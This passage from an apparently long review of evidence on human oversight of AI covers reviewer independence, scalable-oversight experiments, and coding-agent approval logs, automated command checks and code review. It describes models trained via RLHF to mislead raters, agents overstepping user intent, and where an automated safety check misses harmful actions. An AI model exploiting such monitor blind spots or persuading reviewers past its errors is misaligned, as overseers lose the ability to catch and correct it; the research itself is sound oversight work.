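Hiding the first approval removes some of these problems, but two reviewers can still have the same weaknesses. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* argues that a second reviewer improves safety only by failing on different cases or for different reasons. In the earlier example with easy and hard cases, one reviewer missed 64% of the AI's errors. Adding a second reviewer with the same strengths and weaknesses, who could not see the first decision, would reduce this to 44%. Adding one who missed 40% of errors in easy and hard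 cases alike would reduce it to 26%, even though both of these second reviewers have the same average miss rate over all cases.

### Revealing information in stages

Forensic examiners can also be drawn towards an expected answer, because they may know what the police believe. Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006) showed each of five fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had declared a match years earlier. This time, each examiner heard that the pair came from a notorious case of mistaken identification. Three now said that the prints didn't match, one couldn't decide, and one stood by the original conclusion. Five people are too few to estimate how often this happens, but their experience clearly didn't prevent it.

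Dror and colleagues later proposed linear sequential unmasking, in which the examiner studies the mark from the crime scene and records its features before seeing the suspect's print. The examiner can revise the first analysis afterwards, but only within limits, and must record any changes. Information irrelevant to the comparison, such as a confession, stays hidden.

This procedure limits revisions, unlike the judgment-first procedure in the heart-sound experiment, where participants could drop a correct answer as soon as the AI disagreed. A rule that sent every such disagreement to another physician would have given those cases a second review.

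Dror's group also studied fingerprint examiners who work with database software, which lists possible matches with the most similar at the top. In a 2012 experiment, the researchers changed the position of the true match in lists that 23 examiners received as part of their normal work. Examiners were more likely to wrongly declare a match with a print near the top of the list, even when the true match was further down. The position of the true match also affected how often they missed it. Shuffling the list would remove this cue, but examiners would lose a useful guide to where to look first.

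These two experiments show that context and ranking can sway experts. They are weaker evidence that revealing information in stages would help, because they didn't test whether it reduces errors in real casework.

### Changing who pays the checker

A reviewer whose income depends on approval may knowingly approve a case that should be rejected. A large field experiment tested a remedy for this, though with auditors of industrial firms rather than reviewers of AI. In the Indian state of Gujarat, certain plants had to commission pollution audits, and they chose and paid the auditors themselves. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the state regulator to change these arrangements for about half of 473 plants over two years (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

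Those plants were randomly assigned auditors, who received a fixed fee from a central fund. Other inspectors then repeated a random sample of the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors typically reported emissions just below the legal limit even when the true level was higher. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard, and the plants responded by polluting less.

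A lack of time or skill doesn't easily explain the old reports, because random mistakes wouldn't cluster just below the limit. But the researchers changed assignment, payment and rechecking together, so the main result doesn't show which change mattered most. The closest parallel in AI would be a vendor that employs the people who check its system. Changing who pays reviewers wouldn't solve the problem when a salaried nurse gains nothing from approving the AI's advice but accepts it because it sounds right.

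### What the remedies cost in reviewer time

| Remedy | Effect on reviewer time |
|---|---|
| Answering before seeing the AI's answer | Adds time, because the reviewer does the whole task and then compares |
| Waiting for the AI's answer | Adds the length of the wait |
| Written reasons | Add reading time, and more if the reviewer verifies them |
| Explanations that are quick to check | Can save time on hard cases |
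| Accountability for accuracy | Adds time for closer checking and for justifying decisions |
| Second reviewer | Roughly doubles the time for each case that both examine |
| Revealing information in stages | Adds time to record each stage, and someone has to control what the reviewer sees |
| Hiding the AI's ranking | Adds little, unless the ranking was saving the reviewer a search |
| Independent assignment and payment | Adds none to the original review, but rechecks need extra staff |

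The extra time these procedures take matters most where reviewers are already short of time. In the formula catch rate = e × s × i, a procedure that doubles the time per case halves e, the share of cases reviewers can examine. The procedure then has to double i, the independence factor, to keep the catch rate the same.

The forcing designs in the meal experiment would have passed this test. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion at once were about 16% as accurate as people working alone (8% against 49%), while people using the forcing designs were 55% as accurate as people working alone. Reviewers using these designs would have caught more errors in total even if they had reviewed only half as many meals. In the heart-sound experiment, answering first took extra time and brought no improvement, so it would have left a hospital with a backlog worse off.

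A hospital with time to spare might still want its physicians to answer first, because Schlicker and colleagues suggest that independent assessments may help preserve diagnostic skill. An experiment with 40 recordings can't detect that benefit, but Bainbridge's worry that operators lose their skills through disuse is a reason to look for it over months or years.

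## Reviewing a system that knows more than the reviewer

Protecting a reviewer's judgment from outside influence achieves little if that judgment is no better than a guess. Someone who has never studied Lojban, an invented language, can't tell a good translation into it from a bad one, however long they look. This is the ability limit, and it matters more as AI takes on work that its reviewers couldn't do themselves. Such reviewers can question the system, look things up, or get help from a second AI. Each gives them more information, but it may also make them agree with the system more often.

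### Questioning an AI that is usually right

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied this problem as part of research on scalable oversight, which looks for ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors. In their first experiment, 192 people recruited online each answered four hard two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban grammar. For each question, they gave their own answer, questioned GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked without using other sources, and then gave a final answer. The model got three of each person's four questions right when the researchers asked it directly, but participants knew only that it was right most of the time.

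Participants' accuracy rose from 55% before the conversation to 71% after it, but they would have scored 75% by always following the model's direct answer. They ended up with the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's direct answer was wrong, a catch rate of 37.5%. The published averages imply a false rejection rate of about 18%. These two rates give a d′ (the earlier measure of how well reviewers tell good advice from bad) of roughly 0.6, compared with 1.5 for the intensive-care physicians.

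For 20 of those 72 correct answers, the model argued for the right answer during the conversation, although it had given the wrong one when the researchers asked. For another 40, participants caught the model contradicting itself, worked out the answer from its replies to different questions, or both. Looking for contradictions is useful because it requires little knowledge of the subject. But Recchia and colleagues warn that it would probably fail against a model that is consistently wrong or skilled at deception.

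Half of the participants also read two arguments written by the model, one for each answer, before they began asking questions. This didn't significantly improve their overall accuracy. However, they moved less towards the model's answer than other participants did, and they were right more often when it was wrong (p < 0.001). The researchers hadn't planned this last comparison, so it needs repeating. If it holds up, it suggests that some of the missed errors came from deference, because participants had no facts from outside the model to check the arguments against. Participants who read the arguments also gave less accurate probabilities, because they were less confident in a model that was usually right.

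The researchers also told half of the participants about a possible £6 bonus, which made no significant difference. This was a weak test of paying for accuracy because the bonus was so hard to earn. Another AI had to be able to gain at least ten percentage points in accuracy by imitating how the participant questioned the model, and no participant met that standard.

### Twenty minutes of research

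In a second experiment, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions on similar subjects over several weeks. For each question, they estimated the probability of each answer, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and then researched online for about 20 minutes. GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time. After their research, participants who saw only its answer and reasoning were right 74% of the time, about as often as if they had copied its answers.

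Researching the AI's answers made participants more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports existing beliefs. Someone checking an answer about contract law might find that the AI has described a real rule correctly and become more confident, even though the rule doesn't apply to the case. Participants in a second wave of the experiment also grew more confident in the AI's wrong answers, although they earned $15 for almost every question they got right.

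Besides confirmation bias, another possible explanation is that the best search results are misleading. Someone who never saw the AI's answer might then also become more confident in the wrong one. The researchers had ten people work without any AI, and this group averaged 73%, but it is too small to settle the question.

Those ten people's scores varied widely, however. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw the AI's answers, while two others scored 50% and 58%. The standard deviation was 12 percentage points, compared with four among those who saw only the AI's answer and reasoning. Anyone who copied every answer from the AI would have scored 75%, so widespread deference would explain the narrow spread around 74%. Seeing the AI's answers may have helped the weakest researchers and held back the strongest. The two top scorers were able to find most of the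 answers online, so the ability limit was not the same for everyone.

About half of the 106 participants also received a list of questions to research, written by GPT-4 itself. The list didn't help: those who received it were right 73% of the time, and in the first wave they did significantly worse than the others. They became less confident than the others in the AI's correct answers, but no more doubtful of its wrong ones. Subject experts thought that only about 40% of the questions were likely to help a non-expert. A model that can't detect its own errors may not be much better at suggesting questions that would expose them.

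### Knowing things that the AI doesn't

Earlier research was more encouraging. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman and colleagues found that people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than the model alone or people without it. Recchia and colleagues reexamined the conversations to see why.

On the questions that tested factual knowledge, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages in conversations that ended with a right answer and 5.6 in those that ended with a wrong one. The gap was larger when the experiment was repeated (3.6 against 5.8). If participants had succeeded by cross-examining the model, we might expect longer conversations to produce more right answers. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many people gave their own answer when they knew it and accepted the model's when they didn't.

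Suppose a person knows the answers to 30% of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest, scoring 47.5%. A model is right 60% of the time, whether or not the person knows the answer. If the person uses the model's answers only when they would otherwise guess, they score 72% (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6), well above either alone, without finding any flaws in the model's reasoning. With a newer model that is right 95% of the time, the same strategy adds only 1.5 percentage points to the model's score. If the newer model knows everything the person does, the strategy adds nothing.

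The reanalysis doesn't prove that this happened, because difficult questions could cause both longer conversations and more mistakes. It also doesn't explain the gains on reading comprehension questions, which made up the rest of the experiment. On those questions, conversation length had no clear relationship with accuracy.

Still, the idea that people help most where they know more than the AI fits a larger body of evidence. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. According to Recchia and colleagues' summary, people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. They tended to do better than either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. Working together also led to losses in accuracy on decisions but gains in creating content. The losses on decisions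 are discouraging for human review, which consists mostly of decisions. However, the average loss disappeared in the experiments from 2022 and 2023, so it may not apply to newer systems.

Review that lowers accuracy can still be worthwhile if missed errors do more harm than rejected right answers. In Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, people corrected 72 errors and rejected about 103 right answers, so a missed error would have to be only about 1.4 times as bad as a rejected right answer for the review to break even.

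### When people make good work worse

People who lack ability can also spoil work that was already good. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) gave professional tasks to more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Some worked without AI, and others used one of 13 language models. Each task paid $15, plus a $15 bonus if experts graded the work at least 5 out of 7.

On tasks such as writing reports and interpreting data, the average grade rose from 3.5 without AI to 4.3 with it. Experts also graded answers that the models produced alone. Those grades rose by about half a point for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the model, and the best models averaged more than 6. But people using the best models submitted work that averaged about 4.35, well below the models' own answers. People using the weakest models did about as well, improving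 drafts graded about 3.5 to 4.3.

Merali concludes that people can improve AI work only if it is at most slightly better than their own, and that they make better work worse, bringing it closer to their own level. Poor use of the chatbot could also explain the result, since someone who asks only for an outline never sees the model's best answer. The trial is indirect evidence about review because participants were producing work rather than reviewing a finished answer. But they clearly weren't just deferring to the model, because submitting a strong model's full answer would usually have earned them the bonus. The physicians in Goh's trial, who scored far below GPT-4 alone despite having access to it, may have had the same difficulty.

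A reviewer like this would raise the false rejection rate by "correcting" passages that were right, which the override rate alone wouldn't reveal.

People don't limit the gains from stronger models in every profession. Merali (2024), an earlier paper with the same main title, reports a trial in which 300 professional translators completed 1,800 tasks, again with 13 models. A tenfold increase in computing power did raise the grades of the translators' work, by 0.18 standard deviations. Translators may recognise a good suggestion more easily because they can compare each sentence with the original, though neither trial tested that explanation.

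### Helpers that share the system's mistakes

Another AI might find errors that the reviewer can't. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues tested CriticGPT, a model that writes critiques of another model's code. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues summarise the results as mixed: CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than it did alone. There was also a trade-off between finding more real problems and inventing fewer false ones.

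How much a helper improves review depends on which errors it finds. Suppose, as an invented example, that a reviewer catches 40% of a system's errors unaided. With a helper, the reviewer catches 90% of the errors it flags but only 15% of those it misses, because its silence is reassuring. If h is the share of errors that the helper flags, then

catch rate = 0.9h + 0.15(1 − h)

The reviewer catches more than 40% of the errors only if the helper flags more than a third of them. A helper built on the same model as the system might flag 70% of ordinary mistakes but only 20% of the system's own, because the two share blind spots. The reviewer would then catch 67.5% of the ordinary mistakes but only 30% of the system's own. An organisation that tested the process by seeding ordinary mistakes would see a large improvement, even though reviewers were now catching fewer of the system's own mistakes,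 which are the ones that matter.

If reviewers only have time to examine half of the cases unaided, they catch 20% of the errors. If the same helper saves enough time for them to examine every case, they catch 30%. So a helper that shares the system's blind spots can improve review when reviewers are short of time, although it can make review worse when they already have enough.

Real AI helpers seem to make people's errors more like the AI's. For *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. They took the most common answer from three people for each question. Some people worked alone, and others used one of two helpers. One, based on Anthropic's Sonnet, offered up to three possible answers with reasons. The other, based on Google's Gemini, split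 the question into parts and filled in those where its confidence was high. The researchers then compared people's answers with the answers each model gave on its own.

| | No helper | With helper |
|---|---|---|
| People right when Sonnet was wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| People right when Sonnet was right | 76% | 84% |
| People right when Gemini was wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |
| People right when Gemini was right | 78% | 89% |

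Overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% without a helper to 61.7% with Sonnet and 64.5% with Gemini. But people with a helper corrected about two-fifths fewer of the model's errors, which those averages don't show. If a wrong answer counts as a miss, Ghanem's ratio, where 1 means full independence, rises from 1.7 without a helper to 2.1 with Sonnet and 2.2 with Gemini.

The change also did not help safety. In one set of plans, people working alone recognised 89.7% of the unsafe ones, while the two groups with helpers recognised 81.2% and 84.9%. The groups with helpers were better at recognising safe plans.

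Shi and colleagues describe these comparisons as observational, so other differences between the groups may have contributed to the results. On two of the eight sets of questions, the models could search the web when answering alone but not when helping people, so the advice people saw may have been worse than the answers it was compared with.

The Sonnet helper showed alternatives in random order without saying which it preferred, to discourage people from simply following its preferred answer. On some questions about whether a model was lying, that answer was wrong but another suggestion was right. When people chose one of the suggestions in these cases, they picked the right one only 11% of the time, while choosing at random would have been right at least a third of the time. Ignorance alone can't explain a result worse than chance, so either the model wrote more convincing reasons for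 its preferred answer, or people were drawn to the same wrong answers the model gave.

Replacing the human reviewer with a second AI wouldn't solve the problem of shared errors. The correlation between people's errors and a model's was 0.41, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they always coincide. The correlation was 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini, which come from different companies. People working alone were slightly less accurate than either model, but they offered more corrections that the other model couldn't.

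### Training on the reviewer's mistakes

Training can also make a system's errors harder for reviewers to see. When developers train a model on human ratings, raters who miss a type of error end up rewarding it. Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found that training on ratings from people with limited time improved models' ability to convince those people more than it improved the models' accuracy.

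Suppose a system gets 10% of cases wrong. Half of the errors are obvious, and reviewers catch 90% of them. The other half are subtle, and reviewers catch only 10%. Reviewers therefore catch 50% of all errors, and 5% of cases go out wrong. If training removes every obvious error but none of the subtle ones, it halves the system's error rate. But the catch rate falls to 10%, even though the reviewers are as careful and independent as before, and 4.5% of cases still go out wrong. If the original raters missed the subtle errors because they were hurried, their limited attention during training has left later reviewers with errors that are mostly beyond their ability to catch.

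A more capable system may also argue better for its mistakes. Recchia and colleagues cite experiments by Khan and others in which an AI adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time. Judges agreed more often with stronger advisers and so made more mistakes. The experimenters had assigned those advisers the wrong side, whereas a system in ordinary use is wrong less often and usually by accident. Its reviewers therefore have more reason to trust it but less practice at resisting a convincing argument for a wrong answer.

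### Evidence without a verdict

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, warns that reviewers might always defer to an AI if it gives them the answer with a persuasive explanation. Jain and colleagues, also at DeepMind, tested which parts of an AI's advice cause this. They built an AI to check the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini. The checker searched the web, chose quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict with a confidence score. Separate groups of people then checked sentences, each seeing different parts of the checker's output.

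The researchers focused on 280 sentences where the AI had low confidence and was right only 60.5% of the time. People without help were right on 71% of the sentences the AI got right and 62% of those it got wrong. Seeing the search results and quotations raised people's accuracy to 79% when the AI was right and 64% when it was wrong, though the second increase could be due to chance. People who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were right 86% of the time when the AI was right, but did significantly worse than people without help when it was wrong.

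Quotations seem to have given people information they lacked while leaving the conclusion to them. In the earlier formula, they raised s, the ability to see an error, without lowering i, the independence factor. Showing two opposing arguments, each with its own verdict, didn't cause overreliance, but it didn't improve accuracy either. In Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, opposing arguments seemed to help when the model was wrong. The two studies used different tasks, and Jain and colleagues' participants could also search the web, so they may have needed the arguments less.

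In a later round, after many participants had gained practice, quotations no longer improved accuracy on the low-confidence sentences, and showing the full output with its verdict and confidence score reduced it. People without help were right on 82.7% of all the sentences in that round, up from 75.1% in the first. Practice had removed part of the ability limit, but people could still be misled. An organisation that tests a helper only on new reviewers may therefore keep using it after it has become useless or harmful.

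### Sending people only the doubtful cases

Jain and colleagues also tried the division of work that did best in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, in which AI decides the cases where it is confident and people judge the rest. Across all 1,918 sentences, the AI was right 87.7% of the time, while the majority answer from people working without help was right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI had low confidence, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Giving people only those sentences, about 15% of the total, raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

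When people also saw the quotations, accuracy rose to 91.3%. That last gain may be partly due to practice, because participants from earlier rounds could take part again. In the later round, people without help reached 90.3%. The researchers also chose the confidence cutoff using the same sentences they used to measure accuracy, so the method may look slightly better than it would on new sentences.

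Dividing the work this way saves reviewers a great deal of attention, but it leaves the AI's confident mistakes unchecked. The published figures imply that the AI made about 236 errors, only 111 of them in sentences that people saw, so even perfect reviewers couldn't have caught more than 47%. Reviewers who checked every sentence might have caught some of the other 125, but they would also have overruled the AI on many sentences where it was right.

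The method also depends on predicting when the AI is likely to be wrong. Jain and colleagues ran their AI 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence by how often it reached the same verdict. This measure predicted its errors fairly well. Shi and colleagues had less success with a wider range of tasks. Always picking the right source, human or model, for each question would have raised accuracy from 65.3% for Sonnet alone to 78.0%. But across 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and human-model pairing, accuracy averaged 0.3 percentage points below that of the better source alone, even when they chose the best rule for each combination after seeing the results. In the deception tasks, a method based on the model's confidence and one based on the question's content missed many of the same cases where people were right and the model was wrong.

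## Coding agents: approval logs, a planted-command test and code review

People review the work of coding agents at two stages. While the agent works, its user decides whether it may run each command. When the code is finished, another developer usually decides whether to add it to the shared codebase. Software logs both decisions, so there are records of how people review AI in ordinary work as well as in experiments.

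### Approving commands one at a time

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to fix a failing test. The agent may try to run the tests, install a missing package and delete an old folder. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the agent originally asked for approval by default before every file change and every shell command (an instruction to the computer's operating system). To judge a command properly, the user has to work out what it does and whether the task calls for it. At 20 seconds each, 200 of these prompts in a day would take over an hour.

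Claude Code users accept nearly all permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users accepted 93% of them, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported 97%.

A high approval rate is weak evidence of careless review, because most commands are harmless. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a reviewer who rejected only the dangerous ones would approve 99.9% of commands, and someone who approved without reading would approve 100%. Users who reject 3% are rejecting about 30 commands in every 1,000, so nearly all the commands they reject must be harmless. They may reject these because they wanted the agent to do something else.

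The fall in rejections from 7% to 3% is also ambiguous, because users may have become less careful or the agent may have become better at proposing commands they want. Many users also no longer see every prompt. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approves certain shell commands automatically, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. If these users mostly exempted routine commands, the remaining prompts should have been more questionable and the rejection rate should have risen.

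Users are much more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude Code presents for a whole task. This counts against the idea that they simply go along with whatever the agent proposes. But someone may reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach or forgot to mention a requirement. Plans also come up less often than commands and have more effect on what the user gets, so they are more worth checking.

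Reviewing an agent's plan doesn't protect against a dangerous command, since the agent can depart from a plan the user has approved. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do.

### One dangerous command

Anthropic measured a catch rate with seeded errors in a study of 1,053 professional testers hired by a research vendor. The testers used Claude Code in an environment set up for the study, and they knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did not run the dangerous command, because only the text had changed.

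The testers rejected the command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, an automated check that it was about to make the default, and auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, while the testers rejected only six that auto mode allowed.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
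| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both a tester and auto mode would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands (89.6%), just over half a percentage point more than auto mode alone. The testers caught 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but 5% of those it missed, so the commands that auto mode missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

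### Why so many testers said yes

Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other prompts. This decline explains few of the misses, however. If testers had rejected about 17% throughout, they would have caught about 179 commands instead of 143, preventing only 36 of the 910 misses, or 4%.

Fatigue may not explain the whole decline. Testers also learn from 50 harmless prompts to expect more of them, and people can stop searching sooner when targets are rare. Testers who reached 50 prompts may also have differed from the others, for example by approving everything quickly. To separate fatigue from learned trust, researchers could give some testers a break after 50 prompts. A recovery in their catch rate would indicate fatigue, and no recovery would probably mean they had come to trust the agent.

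Tiredness from a long session wasn't the main problem, since 83% of the testers who met the command early also approved it. They may not have read it, they may have read it and trusted the agent, or they may not have known what it did. The study can't show which of these three limits mattered most. Anthropic considered the commands clearly dangerous, but it didn't test whether the same people could recognise them when asked directly. It also didn't vary how much time testers had or what they saw in the prompt, such as a plain description of the command's effect.

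A fourth explanation is that the testers had nothing to lose. They weren't working on their own code, and a command that would ruin a company's database does no harm in a throwaway environment. Some may have understood the command and approved it because it was harmless there. Developers working on their own projects have far more at stake and might catch more dangerous commands. But people who know they are being evaluated may be more careful than usual, so the bias could go either way.

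The study also doesn't report how often the testers rejected harmless commands. If they rejected 3% of them, the same share that ordinary users reject of all prompts, their d′ (the measure of how well reviewers tell good outputs from bad) would be about 0.8. Dell'Acqua's recruiters with the 85% AI, who caught 52% of its mistakes, had a similar d′. On this rough estimate, the testers had some ability to tell dangerous commands from safe ones, and much of their low catch rate came from a strong tendency to approve.

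Anthropic published these results when it announced a product change that the results supported. A vendor ran the study, and the counts are detailed enough to check against one another. But Anthropic compared its product with paid testers, and the product would have looked less good against careful engineers reviewing a few commands on systems they knew.

### Handing routine approvals to an automated check

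Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several paid plans in August 2026. In October, Anthropic announced that it would extend the default to most Claude apps. According to Anthropic's earlier description, actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, run without a check, as do edits inside the project folder. Another AI model checks most other actions, including shell commands, before they run. A quick first stage blocks anything suspicious, and a second stage reasons more carefully about whatever the first blocked. If the check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the agent must stop and ask a person.

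The checking model sees the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't argue for a bad action, and the results of earlier actions, where an attacker might have hidden instructions. When Anthropic included the explanations and results, the check did worse on a set of harmful actions. Removing the explanations resembles hiding the AI's reasons from a human reviewer to protect the reviewer's independence.

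The check has its own trade-off between missed errors and false alarms. Anthropic tested it on 52 real cases where an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents.

| | Harmful actions missed | Ordinary actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 6.6% | 8.5% |
| Both stages | 17% | 0.4% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but lets more harmful actions through. With only 52 harmful cases, the full check's true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had flagged the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as something the user had consented to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" hasn't clearly agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

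Anthropic has since improved the check, but its catch rates of 83% from March and 89% from August don't measure that progress because they come from different sets of actions. In tests by Apollo Research, a safety company, the share of artificial attacks that the check missed fell from 12% to 7% after changes based on earlier attacks.

Anthropic also had a model grade real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for harm. Among these flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is closer to ordinary use than the tester study, but users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

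These results make a reasonable case for automating routine approvals, where the realistic alternative is a person clicking "yes" or switching the prompts off. They are weaker evidence against careful human review. In March, Anthropic said auto mode was not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure, and in August it still recommended that people review changes to such infrastructure themselves. Those reviewers would see fewer prompts and have more at stake than the testers did, but Anthropic hasn't measured how much more they would catch.

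Automating approvals can also shift work to code review. Among business customers that adopted auto mode, its users completed about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase). This may be because busier developers were more likely to choose it, but if auto mode caused the increase, somebody has to review the additional code.

### A company that doubled its output

A pull request usually contains changes to several lines or files, and a reviewer can comment on it, ask for revisions or approve it. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, its chief technology officer had set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer with AI. (Merging adds the change to the shared codebase.)

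Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. By then, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. More developers were also contributing, so total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5 times. The typical pull request also grew, from 35 lines to 61.

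| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of pull requests tripled while the share reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, so roughly nine times as many went without any human review. In the earlier formula, this lowers e, the share of cases that reviewers examine.

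Human reviews also suggest a limit on attention. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month both before and after the increase, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. This would be expected if reviewers had a fixed amount of time for careful review and approved other pull requests without it. But automated reviewers were by then commenting on most pull requests, so people may have had less to add. A reviewer can also read a change carefully and approve it without comment.

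The researchers also found some evidence that reviewers don't trust AI code more than their colleagues' code. They compared AI-authored pull requests with others by the same developer in the same month, adjusting for size. After the company set its goal, the AI-authored ones were about as likely to get a human review, but they received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from the first human review to the merge. Greater trust in AI code might have led to fewer comments and faster approval. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the company decided which pull requests to label as AI-authored, and those may have been more complicated.

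### What stable merge and revert rates can show

The share of pull requests that merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat. The share that were reverts, which undo earlier changes, declined slightly. These two measures are not enough to conclude that quality held up even though people reviewed less.

The merge rate can't support that conclusion, because it depends on the reviewers as well as the code. Suppose 10% of changes are defective, and reviewers block half of those and merge everything else, so 95% of changes merge. Later, 20% are defective, but reviewers block only a quarter of those. The merge rate is still 95%, but three times as many of the merged changes are defective.

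Reverts are more informative because they happen after the merge. If many changes had started breaking the product within days, developers would probably have reverted more of them, so the slight fall in reverts is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. It is weak evidence about defects that nobody has noticed yet, such as security holes, or about code that works but is hard to maintain. Developers can also fix a defect with another change instead of reverting the first. *Who Finishes the Job?*, a paper on follow-up fixes to agent-written code (2026), cites an analysis by Rahman and Shihab in which developers modified agent code less often than human code, but a larger share of their changes to it were corrections.

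He and colleagues looked for such repairs too. They estimate that bug fixes per developer rose to 2.6 times their earlier level, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. AI may have been introducing more bugs, or it may have been helping developers clear a backlog of old ones. In the two weeks after merging an AI-authored change, developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the same codebase, which is some evidence against the first explanation. But the researchers couldn't see whether a fix touched the same code as the AI-authored change.

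These results come from one company that paid for unlimited AI use. Near the end of the period, it also began sending some pull requests through automated approval, so part of the fall in human review came from a decision about where people were needed.

### Reviews of agent code elsewhere

The software analytics company Faros found similar pressure on reviewers in data on 22,000 developers. According to the summary in *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026), median review time rose by 441.5% as teams used more AI, and merges without any review rose by 31.3%. Osmani attributes the unreviewed merges to reviewers who couldn't keep up, and warns that Faros sells products in this market. A pull request can spend most of its review time waiting, so longer review times don't necessarily mean closer reading.

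The evidence from public projects is less consistent. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by coding agents on GitHub, a site where developers share code, and found no recorded review for 61% of them. That figure is a misleading measure of how people treat AI code, because projects differ greatly in how much they review any code. Within projects where the researchers could compare agents with people, the difference in review rates was much smaller.

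| Recorded review in the same projects | Agent's pull requests | Person's pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| AI reviewers only | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| AI and human reviewers | 24.4% | 14.3% |
| Human reviewers only | 5.7% | 16.5% |

People took part in reviewing about 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of those written by people. But about a quarter of human comments on the agents' work were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix something, compared with under 2% on people's work. A pull request with no record of human review may still have been checked by a person, because a developer may read an agent's code before submitting it.

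Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that 40.1% of ag

 pull requests were examined only by the developer who had started the agent, while 21.5% of human pull requests had no independent reviewer. Agent code gets more independent review than human code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author. Counting the developer as the author makes more sense for a test of reviewer independence, since the person who asked for the code usually wants it merged.

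The share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, roughly the same as for human pull requests. People in these public projects were therefore checking more of the agents' work, while the company in He and colleagues' study was checking less.

### Reviewers who approve more as they gain experience

A person's reviewing habits can change even when the share of code that gets reviewed doesn't. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests by coding agents. Approvals made up 30.1% of the first half of their reviews and 36.8% of the second half. These rates are low because many reviews only leave comments. Between the first tenth of their reviews and the last, the number of comments on specific lines fell by 22%, and requests for changes halved.

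Yu and colleagues think habituation under a growing workload best explains this. Approval of human pull requests fell in the same projects over the same period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything. Approval of agent pull requests also followed each reviewer's experience more closely than the date. If the cause were an improvement in the agents, it should have affected new and experienced reviewers alike.

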